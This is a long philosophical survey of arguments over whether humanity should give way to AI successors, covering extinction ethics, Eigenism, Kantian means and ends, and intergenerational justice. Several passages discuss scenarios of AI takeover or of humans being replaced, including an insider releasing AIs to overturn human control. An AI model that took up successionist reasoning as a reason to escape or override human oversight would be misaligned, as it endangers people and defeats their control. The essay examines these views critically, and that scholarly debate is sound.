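She should accept the deal if she is less sure that the machines would win. Suppose that without a deal, the machines get everything with probability *q*, and otherwise humans keep everything, which she considers worth almost nothing. A reliable deal is worth 0.9999 of the maximum, so it is better whenever *q* is below 99.99%. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans would win is enough reason to settle. Doubts about the total view are another reason to accept.

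Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose a similar division, in which people preserve the Earth and its surroundings for existing life and use the rest of the accessible cosmos to create as much value as possible. Humans would give up little here too, since they have so far sent only five probes on course to leave the Solar System. Baum and Owe reject favouritism towards humans as a species, and they find the case for the division strong but not conclusive.

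A compromise also has to last, which Shulman and Bostrom consider the greater challenge because humans would be far outnumbered by faster and more capable minds. One of their suggestions is to ensure that most new digital minds want to keep the agreement. They compare this to how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. It is hard to say whether designing a mind to consent is acceptable, though parents also try to pass on their values.

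### Could extinction become the better option?

Shiller wants humans to make way for successors while human lives are still good. Toby Handfield argues in *A good exit* that a time will probably come when human lives would be bad and it would be better for the species to end, whether or not anything replaces it.

Because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable, humanity can only choose between earlier and later extinction. Handfield thinks the most powerful reasons for delaying it are partial, meaning they depend on a generation's own attachments. People want their grandchildren to continue their research, institutions and music. The last generation will have no one to continue theirs, whenever it lives.

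In Handfield's model, the well-being of a generation *i*, in a history with *n* generations, is

*w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*n*) = *p*<sub>*i*</sub> + *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*n*),

where *p* stands for goods that the generation enjoys by itself and *s* for goods that depend on later generations carrying on its projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generation has private goods worth 10 and would gain another 4 if one more generation followed. Conditions have become so harsh that the next generation's lives would be worth −20. By having children, the present generation would raise its own well-being from 10 to 14, but the sum over both generations would fall from 10 to −6. Its partial reasons favour carrying on, and its impartial reasons favour stopping.

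Impartial reasons reverse in this way only if *all* later generations would be wretched too, since otherwise a bad century might be worth enduring for many good ones. Handfield thinks this is almost certain to happen if the species survives long enough. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth, and people who moved elsewhere would eventually run out of usable energy.

The argument holds if its assumptions are true, but it gives no reason to hurry, because five billion years is more than 16,000 times as long as humans have existed. The argument also applies to any superintelligence that can suffer, because machines need energy too.

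Shiller claims that replacement would do people little harm, and says that the last humans would have their artificial children for company. Handfield's model helps in judging this claim. In the model, the continuation of a culture matters more than the continuation of a biological species. If the machines took up human science and music, the last people might keep most of the goods that depend on successors. If the machines were happy but cared nothing for what people had done, the loss would be severe, and Shiller's claim might be wrong.

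### Three views of extinction

*Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (Vilaça, 2026) is a critical response to a 2025 article by Émile Torres, which sorts views about human extinction into three groups. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. According to *equivalence* views, which Torres favours, nothing else about extinction would be bad. According to *further-loss* views, the absence of humanity would also be a loss, in addition to any harm from the process of dying out. *Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, although most oppose killing anyone.

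The map was not designed for replacement in particular, but it shows why people who all say they oppose extinction can disagree about it.

| View | Humans choose to die out and happy machines follow | Machines kill everyone and then live happily |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Nothing bad about it | Terrible, and the machines' happiness doesn't make up for it |
| Further-loss, if only total well-being counts | Good if the machines are happier than people would have been | Could still be better than human survival |
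| Further-loss, if human culture or history also counts | Bad, unless the machines carry on what matters | Bad because of the killing and perhaps because of the loss |
| Pro-extinctionist, because life contains suffering | Good that humans stop, but bad if the machines can suffer | The killing is wrong, and the machines may bring new suffering |

Only the view in the second row can make violent replacement look like an improvement, and it does this by relying on the strong form of replaceability. Equivalence theorists don't object to Shiller's gradual decline, but they needn't see a reason for it either, since people who are never born lose nothing. Shiller doesn't fit neatly into any of the groups. He thinks humans' continued existence would be a loss, because of what could have existed instead.

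### The charge of suicidal compassion

In September 2026 AI Frontiers published an advocacy essay that treats this reasoning as a threat to national security and calls utilitarians in AI companies an "insider threat". The essay recommends the moral theory that Dan Hendrycks sets out in *Eigenism* (2026), and a forum post, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, credits him with the essay as well.

The essay argues that utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally, whatever their species, so they would have to prefer a universe full of AIs if AIs could be much happier than people. Many people who shape AI have utilitarian leanings, and they could endanger humanity without wanting it to die out. Suppose the public voted to keep humans in control of society. A utilitarian who thought this would waste an enormous amount of future happiness might release AIs capable of overturning the decision,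 and accept the risk that everyone would die. The essay therefore concludes that the US government should block utilitarian influence on AI development.

The scenario of a deliberate release is a guess about how people would behave, and the evidence for it is thin. AI Frontiers cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. These figures are estimates rather than survey results, and a person can think AI morally superior without being a utilitarian. The essay also lists marriages and shared houses that connect Anthropic staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, but these ties don't show what anybody would do in an emergency.

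Utilitarians have several replies, some of which appear in the comments on the forum post. They may doubt that AIs will be happy, or fear that AIs will be miserable. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they may also expect an uncontrolled superintelligence not to care about anyone's well-being, which gives them a utilitarian reason to be careful. This reply is weaker if the AI would have a good life anyway, and one commenter notes that an AI might be very good at looking after itself.

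Another commenter objects that the essay rejects impartiality mainly because its conclusion is unwelcome. Slave owners would have disliked the conclusions of impartial ethics too. That is a fair warning, but equal consideration doesn't by itself require people to give way to successors, and the same reply applies to Page's charge of speciesism.

Utilitarians can also point to the 0.01% compromise. The essay dismisses it as a terrarium for humans, but it would give them a billion stars. The essay is right, though, that a compromise doesn't settle what a utilitarian should do if only one side can survive. On the total view, the answer depends only on which side would have more well-being.

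### Weighting care by connection

Hendrycks would avoid this result by giving more weight to those with whom one has more in common. Eigenism starts from the idea that a person's identity is a pattern of memories, values and relationships, and that parts of this pattern exist in other people. To judge an outcome, an agent adds up

*c* × *w*

for every being, where *w* is the being's well-being and *c*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the agent's pattern it carries. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everybody. Eigenists choose something in between. When several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they share the credit for it.

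The sharing rule is meant to stop huge populations from outweighing everyone else. Suppose a community's pattern has ten equal pieces. One member alone carries six, and she and three others all carry the remaining four. Her *c* is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and theirs is 0.1 each. If everyone's well-being is 100, the sum is 100. If we then add a hundred trillion AIs that carry the four shared pieces and have lives barely worth living, with a well-being of 1, almost all the credit for those pieces passes to them, and the sum falls to about 60 + 0.4 = 60.4. On the total view, the same AIs would add a hundred trillion units of well-being.

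Eigenism blocks replacement by crowds of barely happy AIs, but not necessarily by the very happy ones that Shiller has in mind. If the AIs replaced the four people completely and kept only the common pieces, the sum would be 0.4 times the AIs' well-being, which would exceed 100 once each AI was more than two and a half times as well off as a person. Hendrycks expects alien AIs to share almost none of humanity's history. But even if they carried only 1% of the pattern, the sum would exceed 100 if they were more than 100 times as well off as people, and the digital utility monster in his example is thousands of times more blissful. Language models also learn from human writing, so their share of the pattern may not be small.

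*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* raises further problems. Similarity doesn't seem to matter morally, since nobody has more reason to help a stranger who shares her favourite colour. The sharing rule also implies that if someone is being tortured, creating a million copies of him who are tortured too makes things hardly any worse. By Hendrycks's own rough estimates, a person should give herself about 360 billion times as much weight as a stranger abroad, so her next meal would matter more than feeding everyone in India. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative, but an adjustment large enough to avoid this result would change the theory a great deal.

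Hendrycks's case is stronger when it turns to public office. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a digital utility monster. Most people would call that a betrayal, because the mayor works for the residents. The example is convincing, but it doesn't need Eigenism. We don't have to measure how much information a lawyer and her client share to know that she owes him more than she owes a stranger. Shulman and Bostrom accept that communities may be entitled to favour their own members, but they point out that an AI might be a member too. If it had worked for years as an adviser or in a factory, it might have closer ties to its human colleagues than people on the other side of the world have.

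## Does humanity have a value that no successor could inherit?

Shiller considered whether something about humans might be irreplaceable and found no good candidate. Several philosophers think humanity as a whole is irreplaceable because it is valuable for its own sake, beyond how well its members' lives go. In their view, a world of happier machines would still lack something that this world has.

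### Frick on the final value of humanity

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. The first, which underlies Bostrom's enormous numbers, is that more happy lives make the world better. The second, which Frick defends, is that humanity has final value, much as natural wonders, works of art and cultures do, and that anyone who properly appreciates this value will try to keep humanity going.

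The first reason has the odd consequence that, if only the number of happy lives mattered, it would be just as good for trillions of people to live all at once and then die out as for the same number to live one generation after another. Frick thinks people can cherish, protect or savour something without wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people can want to preserve without wanting a second one. But she points out that humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees grow as the old ones die. Frick's view therefore calls for new people, but only enough to keep humanity flourishing.

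Frick finds humanity special mostly because humans can use complex language, reason, respond to moral considerations, make and enjoy art, do science and remember their history. He imagines humans among whom every generation starts from scratch, knowing nothing of the one before. The species would survive, but much of what people mean by "humanity" would be gone. Finneron-Burns adds a virus that leaves everyone alive but unable to reason, and a catastrophe that spares one man and one woman who can't rebuild the population. Humans survive in both cases, but that would comfort few of the people who worry about extinction.

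These examples show that people value more than human bodies, but they also make it easier to imagine a successor with the same value. Machines might one day reason, make art and do science too. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says his term "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. So Frick's list explains why humanity is precious, but not why it is irreplaceable. A museum that burned a painting and hung up a perfect copy would have lost something, even though the copy had the same composition and colours.

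### Cohen's bias towards existing value

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave an explanation that fits the museum example. In "A Truth in Conservatism" (2004), he distinguishes the amount of value in the world from the particular things that have it, and defends a bias in favour of existing valuable things. Suppose something is worth 5 units. People could add another thing worth 5, or destroy the first and make something worth 10. The total is 10 either way, so anyone who cares only about totals will be indifferent. Cohen thinks sane people prefer the first option, because the second destroys something valuable. They may even have reason to keep the original when its replacement would be worth somewhat more.

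Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* groups Cohen with Frick, since on both views humanity is an existing thing of value that people should conserve. Cohen's principle contradicts the strong form of replaceability without requiring that humans be better than machines. If happy machines had come first and considered making way for happier humans, the principle would have favoured keeping the machines. The principle also stops the regress of stages, because it implies that nothing becomes a mere means just because something better is now possible.

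A critic could call this status quo bias, the mistake of preferring an option only because it is the current one. An investor who wants the highest return makes this mistake by keeping a bad share out of habit. But a mother who wouldn't swap her son for a more gifted boy isn't making it, because she was never trying to get the best available child.

A more serious difficulty for a conservative is that Shiller's gradual plan doesn't destroy any existing person. The conservative therefore has to say that the human form of life is itself worth keeping. This is a natural view to take of languages. When the last speaker of a language dies naturally, something valuable is lost, even if her grandchildren speak a language with a richer literature. But Cohen's bias gives people only some reason to keep what exists, which might not be enough if the machines' lives were a million times better.

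### Scheffler's reasons for caring

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, starts from what people already value. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, a review of the book, set out the four kinds of reasons he finds:

- **Interest.** Much of what people do, such as medical research, would lose its point if humanity were about to end.
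- **Love.** People care about humanity itself and would grieve for it.
- **Valuation.** To value something is partly to want it to last, and art, traditions and friendships would all disappear with humanity.
- **Reciprocity.** Future people depend on present people for their existence, and present people depend on them for much of the worth of what they do now.

According to Meijers and Wolters, Scheffler also holds that a thing's value gives people a reason to make more of it only if they value it themselves. This threatens the step from "superintelligence would be wonderful" to "people should build it", since nobody can be attached to a being that doesn't exist yet. But Faggella could reply that he is already attached to consciousness and wants more of it. On Scheffler's view, he would then have a reason to build a successor, just as other people have a reason to keep humanity going.

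That reply exposes a weakness that the philosopher Hilary Greaves identifies in her own review. Scheffler mostly describes what people care about, so the question "Why worry about future generations?" becomes "Why love humanity?", which is hardly easier to answer. She also thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to want humanity to survive because this makes one's own life feel more worthwhile, when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading because he thinks people have an interest in humanity's survival partly because they already care about it. Greaves replies that the reasons of interest then add nothing to the reasons of love.

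Greaves is right that this doesn't prove humanity has final value. A successionist who doesn't love humanity has made no error that Scheffler can identify. But most people do love humanity, and they don't need proof of its final value to act on that love, just as they don't need proof of their parents' final value to visit them.

Scheffler says that what matters is that the "causal and temporal chain of generations" continues. Crocker (2021) doubts that the familiar kind of causal link is so important, and argues that people would and should care about those who come after them even if the link were very unfamiliar. If Crocker is right, beings who came from a laboratory, such as machines, might belong to the chain too, but some of Scheffler's four reasons would apply to them more than others. Machines could continue medical research and perhaps choral singing, but the singing would only partly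 console someone who loves humanity for itself, because she would still lose what she loves.

### Loyalty and the charge of speciesism

Bernard Williams, who denied that there is any cosmic point of view, thought people could be loyal to humanity without first proving that it deserves their loyalty. In "The Human Prejudice", he defends the ordinary practice of treating "she's a human being" as a reason to help someone. Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists seldom offer a person's race as a sufficient reason. They usually add false claims about intelligence or character, and their position fails without them, whereas people who favour human beings don't need such claims.

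This reply is not very strong, because a racist who admitted that he had no further reason would be no better than one who claimed to have one. Williams's better point is that some loyalties are acceptable without ranking one person above another. A man who rescues his sister before a stranger needn't think that she is the superior person.

Williams tests the idea with a story about benevolent, fair-minded aliens who rule the Earth and conclude that this part of the universe would be better without humans. Some people find the aliens' reasoning convincing and want to help. Williams thinks the only question left to ask these people is "Which side are you on?"

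Peter Singer answered that people ask this in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence anyone with doubts, and that it is often right to oppose one's own side. That is true, but it isn't enough for Singer's argument. A soldier who thinks his country's war is unjust may refuse to fight, but it doesn't follow that he should help the enemy wipe out his village, even if the enemy would make better use of the land.

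However, loyalty does not provide a value that everyone must recognise. If humans may favour their own kind, so may machines, and an impartial judge would have no reason to prefer either. Finneron-Burns accepts that it wouldn't matter from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots wrote the music, but says it matters to human beings that humans do. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She also says that a future in which intelligent life continues without humans would be no better than human extinction. This goes too far if the machines would be conscious and happy, because kinship explains why their happiness would console people less but doesn't make it worthless.

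### Fanciullo's challenge

Frick and Scheffler say that humanity's survival has some value beyond the well-being of future people. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, asks how much. He compares extinction, which he labels B, with several futures in which people go on being born indefinitely. He supposes that humanity dies out because the last generation has no children, so that the badness of killing doesn't affect the comparison. The table gives his outcomes and, between C and D, two more that matter to the argument.

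| Future lives | Compared with extinction, if only well-being counts | If survival has additional value |
|---|---|---|
| A: all miserable | Worse | Worse |
| C: all barely not worth living | Worse | Presumably worse |
| Just over half barely not worth living, the rest barely worth living | Worse | ? |
| Half barely worth living, half barely not | Equal | Better |
| D: all barely worth living | Better | Better |

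D can be turned into C in small steps, each of which changes one life from barely worth living to barely not worth living. If only well-being counts, survival stops being better than extinction exactly halfway. If survival has additional value, it must still stop being better at some point, and Fanciullo challenges anyone who holds this view to say where.

Suppose there will be 1,000 future people, and each life scores either +1 or −1. With 500 of each, the total is 0, so any additional value makes survival better than extinction. If one of the good lives were bad instead, the total would be −2, and survival would be better only if the additional value outweighed that deficit.

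If survival is no longer better, humanity's additional value is at most 2 units, the difference between a life that is barely worth living and one that barely isn't. That is absurdly little for something that philosophers compare to great works of art. If survival is still better, it stops being better at some larger number of bad lives, which is 550 if humanity's additional value is 100 and 600 if it is 200. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between such numbers.

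A defender could say that some things are too different for exact comparison. Neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, for example, and one more good paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Derek Parfit called such things "imprecisely equal". Perhaps extinction and a slightly unhappy future are imprecisely equal too. Fanciullo accepts that this is coherent. But C is presumably worse than extinction, so somewhere along the sequence "imprecisely equal" must turn into "worse", and that point looks just as arbitrary.

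He concludes that counting only well-being is simpler. He doesn't claim to have disproved the other views, because humanity's additional value might have a definite size that nobody knows how to discover.

Not knowing the size is a weaker objection than it seems, because anyone who recognises more than one good thing has the same problem. Nobody can say how much longer a commute has to be before it outweighs a better view from the kitchen, but that doesn't mean views have no value. The problem arises even within well-being, because judging that a life is barely worth living means weighing its friendships against its illnesses, and there is no principled rate of exchange for those either. The halfway point looks exact only because the example assigns every life a score of +1 or −1.

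The argument also tests humanity's additional value only where people's lives are close to worthless. Frick says that people have reason to keep humanity going in a flourishing state, not to see that it "grimly soldiers on". So humanity's additional value could be large when people flourish and shrink to nothing as their lives cease to be worth living. Survival would then stop being better than extinction at or near the halfway point, much as Fanciullo prefers, but this would not show that the additional value is tiny everywhere.

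### Extinction or replacement?

Fanciullo compares human survival with a future that contains nobody. For the stage claim, the more important comparison is with a future that contains machines. Let *W* be the total well-being of future humans, *h* the additional value of humanity's survival, and *M* the total well-being of the machines that would replace them. Keeping humanity is better if

*W* + *h* > *M*.

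Suppose that *W* is 1,000 and *M* is 1,500. Humanity should stay if *h* is more than 500. If *h* were 600 however people lived, human survival would also be better than extinction when *W* was −500, a future with far more misery than happiness. That conclusion is hard to accept, but it doesn't follow if *h* is 600 only when people flourish. If the machines would be a thousand times happier than people, however, *M* would be 1,000,000, and *h* would have to be more than 999,000. Someone who thinks humanity should survive even then has to believe that its additional value is enormous, or object to replacement for reasons that don't depend on adding up value.

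None of this supports the stage claim. If Fanciullo is right and *h* is zero, people still have reason to prevent extinction, because future human lives would be good for the people living them. Those lives have final value. Fanciullo and Frick disagree about whether humanity has value *beyond* that of its members' lives, but both reject the idea that it is merely instrumental. However, a view that counts only well-being gives no reason to keep humanity if happier beings could take its place.

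### Robots as a fallback

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) want successors for almost the opposite reason. They hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that people should try to prevent extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus slowly made extinction unavoidable, they argue, humanoid robots could preserve some of that value. Some robots would learn to imitate particular people, like the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* that studies a sick girl so it can take her place if she dies. They expect that people would never agree on whom to copy or which traits to pass on, so they would leave the choice to a carefully trained algorithm.

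Here humans are the end that machines serve. The robots might even rebuild life from chemicals and steer its evolution towards creatures like humans. In that case, the robots would be the boot loader for a new humanity.

It is less clear what the robots would preserve in the meantime. Lavazza and Vilaça expect that the robots would probably not be conscious in the way people are, but could still have knowledge and behave well towards one another. They suggest that the robots would have a new kind of value, between intrinsic and instrumental, which comes partly from their continuity with humans. It would be simpler to say that the robots would have final value because of their history, as Lincoln's pen might, but this value would be a small part of what humanity is worth.

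Conscious robots would be worth much more, but it would be odd to say that they had *preserved* humanity's value. If a library loses a manuscript in a fire and buys a finer one, its collection is worth as much as before, but it hasn't saved the manuscript. Similarly, conscious successors would have their own final value. Cohen's view implies that people could be glad of that and still regard the end of humanity as a loss.

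Erler (2024) raises two doubts about the proposal in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*. The first is that it accepts extinction too soon. Working to prevent disasters, including those AI could cause, might do more good than building successors. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might stop a rogue superintelligence from interfering with the plan. Erler replies that if friendly machines could do that, they could presumably stop it from killing everyone in the first place. He grants that some insurance is sensible, because nobody can be sure prevention will work.

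Erler's second doubt concerns successors without consciousness. Few people would want extra decades of life as an unconscious sleepwalker, even to write a great novel, if nobody would ever consciously read it. Erler also imagines a world of systems like the game-playing program AlphaZero, each making great advances in some field of science or culture, with no conscious being to observe them. Like Bostrom's Disneyland without children, such a world seems to contain very little of value.

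The case for successors is much stronger if they are conscious, and Erler thinks it would be stronger still if people could *become* them, keeping their memories and personalities. Humanity would then end as a biological species without anybody dying. People who want to merge with machines hope for this, and it would largely avoid the problem of inheritance, because the individuals who had the value would still exist.

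### Could a successor finish the work?

In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it includes long-term endeavours that are still incomplete. Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) develops this remark into a theory. Some activities have "perpetuation-value", which means they are worth continuing but have no end goal. Friendship is one, and art is probably another. Science has "progress-value" because people can get closer to its goal, the systematic understanding of nature.

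Scheffler's reasons mostly concern perpetuation, so they would be satisfied if culture stayed as it is for ever. Knutzen thinks extinction would also be bad because it would cut off progress, which can matter apart from well-being. If physicists a thousand years from now found a single theory of all the forces of nature, he thinks the discovery would make humanity's future more meaningful even if it made nobody happier. He compares science to a relay race that lasts for many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they never see.

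The stage claim raises the question of whether a machine could finish humanity's work. Knutzen writes of future human beings carrying the baton, but on his view it doesn't matter *which* people finish the work, and he says it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mainly about one's own contribution. That makes it harder to insist that a human must finish it. But a machine might finish the work without the result being humanity's achievement, just as a relay team would not win by giving its baton to a motorcyclist, even though the baton would arrive sooner.

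Both comparisons fit parts of science. A cure for malaria is like the parcel of medicine, and it would be absurd for a patient to refuse it because a machine discovered it. Understanding why the universe exists is more like the race, because people want to understand it themselves. If a superintelligence found the answer and no human could follow it, physics might be complete, but human curiosity would be no better satisfied than it is now.

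Knutzen considers people who form a chain of lights that would make a beautiful pattern from space, where nobody will ever see it. He agrees that this would be pointless, but says science differs because it serves genuine values and gives meaning to the people who take part. If unconscious machines went on exchanging proofs after humanity was gone, that would be pointless for much the same reason as the lights.

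A similar question arises about debts to the past. Fanciullo cites an argument by Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard that extinction would wrong people who made grave sacrifices for later generations, since those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later generations exist and have good lives. Minsky and Kulveit disagree about whether machine successors would honour such a debt or betray it. The answer presumably depends on what the dead were trying to achieve. For example, a doctor who died fighting smallpox wanted to end deaths from the disease, but not through human extinction.

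Progress-value is the easiest value in this debate to pass on to a successor, so it supports the stage claim the most. If the main reason to keep humanity going were to complete science, and a conscious superintelligence could complete it sooner, much of humanity's importance would lie in having built one. Knutzen offers unfinished business as one reason among several to survive, not as the main one, and admits that it wouldn't apply if humanity had finished all its projects or had never begun any. People would then have to rely on things they want to continue rather than complete, such as their friendships, which a more capable successor can't take over for them.

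## May people be treated as a means to a future they will not share?

Even if a superintelligence would be worth more than humanity, that wouldn't settle what people may do to one another to bring it about. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of the limits on how people may be treated, in terms of means and ends.

### Kant's formula of humanity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant tells people to treat humanity (the capacity to choose ends by reason), in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Because of the word "merely", the formula doesn't prohibit using people as means, as *Never Merely as a Means* explains. For example, waiters use customers to get tips, and customers use waiters to get dinner.

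The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes several accounts of what it means to use someone. On one account, I use you if I do something to or with you for some purpose and intend your presence or participation to help achieve it. A passenger uses a bus driver in this sense. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child falling through a balcony railing does not use the spectator, who is in the way.

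Philosophers have two main readings of what it takes to use someone *merely* as a means. Both come from Kant's example of a man who borrows money and secretly intends never to repay it. Kant says the lender can't agree to this treatment or share its end.

Onora O'Neill develops the point about agreement into the *possible consent* reading, on which people can consent to something only if they could prevent it by refusing. The lender can't refuse the fraud because he doesn't know about it, and the victim of a mugging can't prevent it by refusing because the mugger will take her wallet anyway. But a collapsed jogger can't refuse either, and a passer-by who restarts his heart does nothing wrong.

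On the *end-sharing* reading, the test is whether the person being used could rationally adopt the user's aim. In one version, she can't if that aim would defeat one of her own that she wouldn't give up. A patient who plans to attend his daughter's wedding can't share a surgeon's aim of removing his heart. Competition is a problem for this reading, because a tennis player can't share her opponent's aim of winning the title, yet a fair match wrongs nobody.

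Both readings have flaws, but they give the same result in many cases. Suppose an AI company tells its customers that it is building a helpful assistant, but spends their subscription fees on building humanity's replacement. The customers can't refuse to fund a plan they have never heard of, and most of them couldn't share its aim, because it would ruin their hopes for their grandchildren. On both readings, the company uses them merely as means. But if it announced the plan, a customer who agreed with Faggella could willingly pay for it. The company can therefore treat some people acceptably and wrong others in the same project.

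### Parfit's doubts

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit questions whether treating people merely as means is always wrong. He suggests a rough definition: I treat you merely as a means if I use you and regard you as a mere tool, ignoring your well-being and moral claims. A gangster might regard a barista this way, but he does nothing wrong if he orders a coffee and pays for it, however bad his attitude.

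The definition also fails to cover some wrongdoers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a man who makes a false promise may still care about his victim a little, and would drop the plan if it were going to bankrupt her. He doesn't see her only as a tool, but he still cheats her. Likewise, an engineer might release a machine that he expects to kill everyone, and sincerely grieve for them. He wouldn't be treating people merely as means in Parfit's sense, but that would hardly excuse him.

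Parfit also gives a counterexample to the possible consent reading. Suppose you can save a witness from a murderer only by telling her a lie that she will pass on to him. She couldn't lie convincingly if she knew the plan, so she can't consent to it beforehand, but you are hardly treating her merely as a means.

These doubts are good ones, and they limit what anyone can prove by complaining that a company treats humanity as a boot loader. The complaint describes an attitude, but to show that the company acts wrongly, a critic should point to what it does to people, such as deceiving them, coercing them or risking their lives.

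The phrase "mere means" is also ambiguous. A post on Philosophy News complains that Kantians use it for acting on people without their consent, although it naturally suggests denying that they have final value. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can fully accept that each person has final value. The complaint is fair, and it matters here because the stage claim is about value. Someone could reject that claim and still be willing to sacrifice people for a greater good, or accept it and never harm anyone.

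### Does the formula protect a civilisation?

A civilisation can consent, refuse and pursue ends only through its members, so Kant's formula protects them and not the civilisation as a separate thing. If everybody freely decided to have no children, humanity would die out without anyone having used anyone else. Shiller excludes force from his plan for replacement, so the formula gives no clear reason to reject it. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity would still be a loss needs a different argument, such as Frick's.

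The formula may also apply to some machines. A superintelligence that could truly choose its ends by reason might have the same claim as a human being not to be treated merely as a means. It would then be wrong to build it merely as a tool.

A superintelligence could also wipe people out without using them. If it covered the world's farmland with solar panels, perhaps for a worthless purpose, everyone would starve even though they contributed nothing to its plan. A ban on using people merely as means doesn't cover this case, but Kant's other requirement, to treat people as ends, does. He thinks people can violate this requirement without using anyone, for example by showing contempt.

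### Kant on the generations that build

Kant was also troubled that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, laying the foundations of a building in which only the last will live. His *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) supposes that nature intends human beings to develop their reason fully and by their own efforts, which takes far longer than one lifetime. He finds this arrangement puzzling but accepts it as necessary, because individuals die while the species continues.

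Kant could therefore accept part of the stage claim, that people's labour serves a future they won't see. But the people who eventually live in his building are human, and if humanity is merely a stage on the way to superintelligence, no human generation will live there. In his essay, Kant also describes a pattern in history without giving anyone permission to enforce it. Nature has no duties, but a government does, and one that worked its citizens to death for progress would violate the formula he published a year later.

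### Herzen's protest, and Berlin's

The Russian radical Alexander Herzen wrote *From the Other Shore* after the European revolutions of 1848 had failed. A speaker in the book asks whether people alive today must be caryatids, the carved women who hold up buildings, "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous* (Maden, 2023) quotes a translation in which the speaker also compares them to galley slaves hauling a barge through mud under a flag that promises progress in the future. He says that an infinitely remote goal is a deception, and that a real goal must be closer, such as a labourer's wage or pleasure in the work.

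The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made this protest famous. Writing about Herzen in The New York Review of Books in 1979, he stressed that people who kill thousands today for the happiness of millions later can't know that the happiness will ever come, while the deaths are certain. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he added that eggs get broken while "the omelet remains invisible". But he thought sacrifices and even coercion may be justified for short-term goals if people are desperate enough.

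A defender of the stage claim could reasonably answer that building superintelligence is no longer a remote goal. But most of its supposed value lies in the billions of years that follow, which nobody can foresee any better than Herzen's contemporaries could foresee the twentieth century. Berlin would object to anyone who ruined lives now and justified it by the happiness of minds in other galaxies, but not to building a superintelligence as such.

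It is less clear that Herzen agreed with Berlin. *The Invisible Future* (2025), a blog essay, points out that the line about caryatids comes from a character in a dialogue. The same character expects a revolution in which the innocent and the guilty will die side by side, and he doesn't think anyone should regret it. He says each phase of history is "an aim achieved, not a means", with its own good that perishes with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Berlin sometimes attributed his own beliefs to Herzen. Still, Herzen condemns left-wing terror elsewhere in the book, and writes that the republic is for man and not man for the republic.

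The character's position is more useful here than Berlin's tidier version because the character rejects the stage claim but still accepts the catastrophe. A successionist could likewise say that humanity was worth having for its own sake and that its time is now over. Having final value therefore doesn't guarantee anyone's safety, and protecting the living also requires Berlin's objection to killing them.

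### Rawls on fairness between generations

John Rawls discusses both complaints in the section of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) on justice between generations. Herzen had called human development a kind of "chronological unfairness", because later people profit from earlier people's work without making the same sacrifices. Rawls thinks that Herzen's and Kant's reactions are natural but misplaced. Later generations can do nothing for us in return for what we do for them. Nobody can change this, so it is neither just nor unjust, but the way institutions deal with it can be unjust.

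Rawls therefore asks how much people would agree to save for their successors if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, in the later version of his theory they choose a rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Under this rule, each generation must save until just institutions are secure. After that, it need only maintain those institutions and leave its descendants at least as much as it received.

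Rawls thinks there are limits to what one generation can be asked to sacrifice for later ones. He worries that utilitarians would impose heavy sacrifices on poor generations to benefit much richer ones. He also denies that the last stage of history gives the whole process its meaning, since generations "are not subordinate to one another any more than individuals are".

Rawls would not object to a generation paying for AI research to help its grandchildren. He also allows citizens to save for "grand projects", though he doesn't think justice requires them to. For public spending beyond what justice requires, he wants close to unanimous agreement, including on who pays. A superintelligence built for its own sake would be a grand project, so in his view a bare majority couldn't make everyone else fund it.

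Rawls's theory wasn't designed to decide whether to create a new kind of citizen. His method assumes that the people choosing the rule already exist. A successionist might object that those people could turn out to be machines, and that if there will be a thousand machines for every human, anyone who might be either would have a strong reason to favour machines. But whether those machines ever exist depends on which rule people choose.

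### Cathedral builders and parents

Consequentialists can reply that it is also wrong to refuse every sacrifice for the future. If a generation closed its laboratories, let its sea walls crumble and buried toxic waste beside its rivers, it would avoid being used as a means to other people's future, but its grandchildren would have good reason to hate it.

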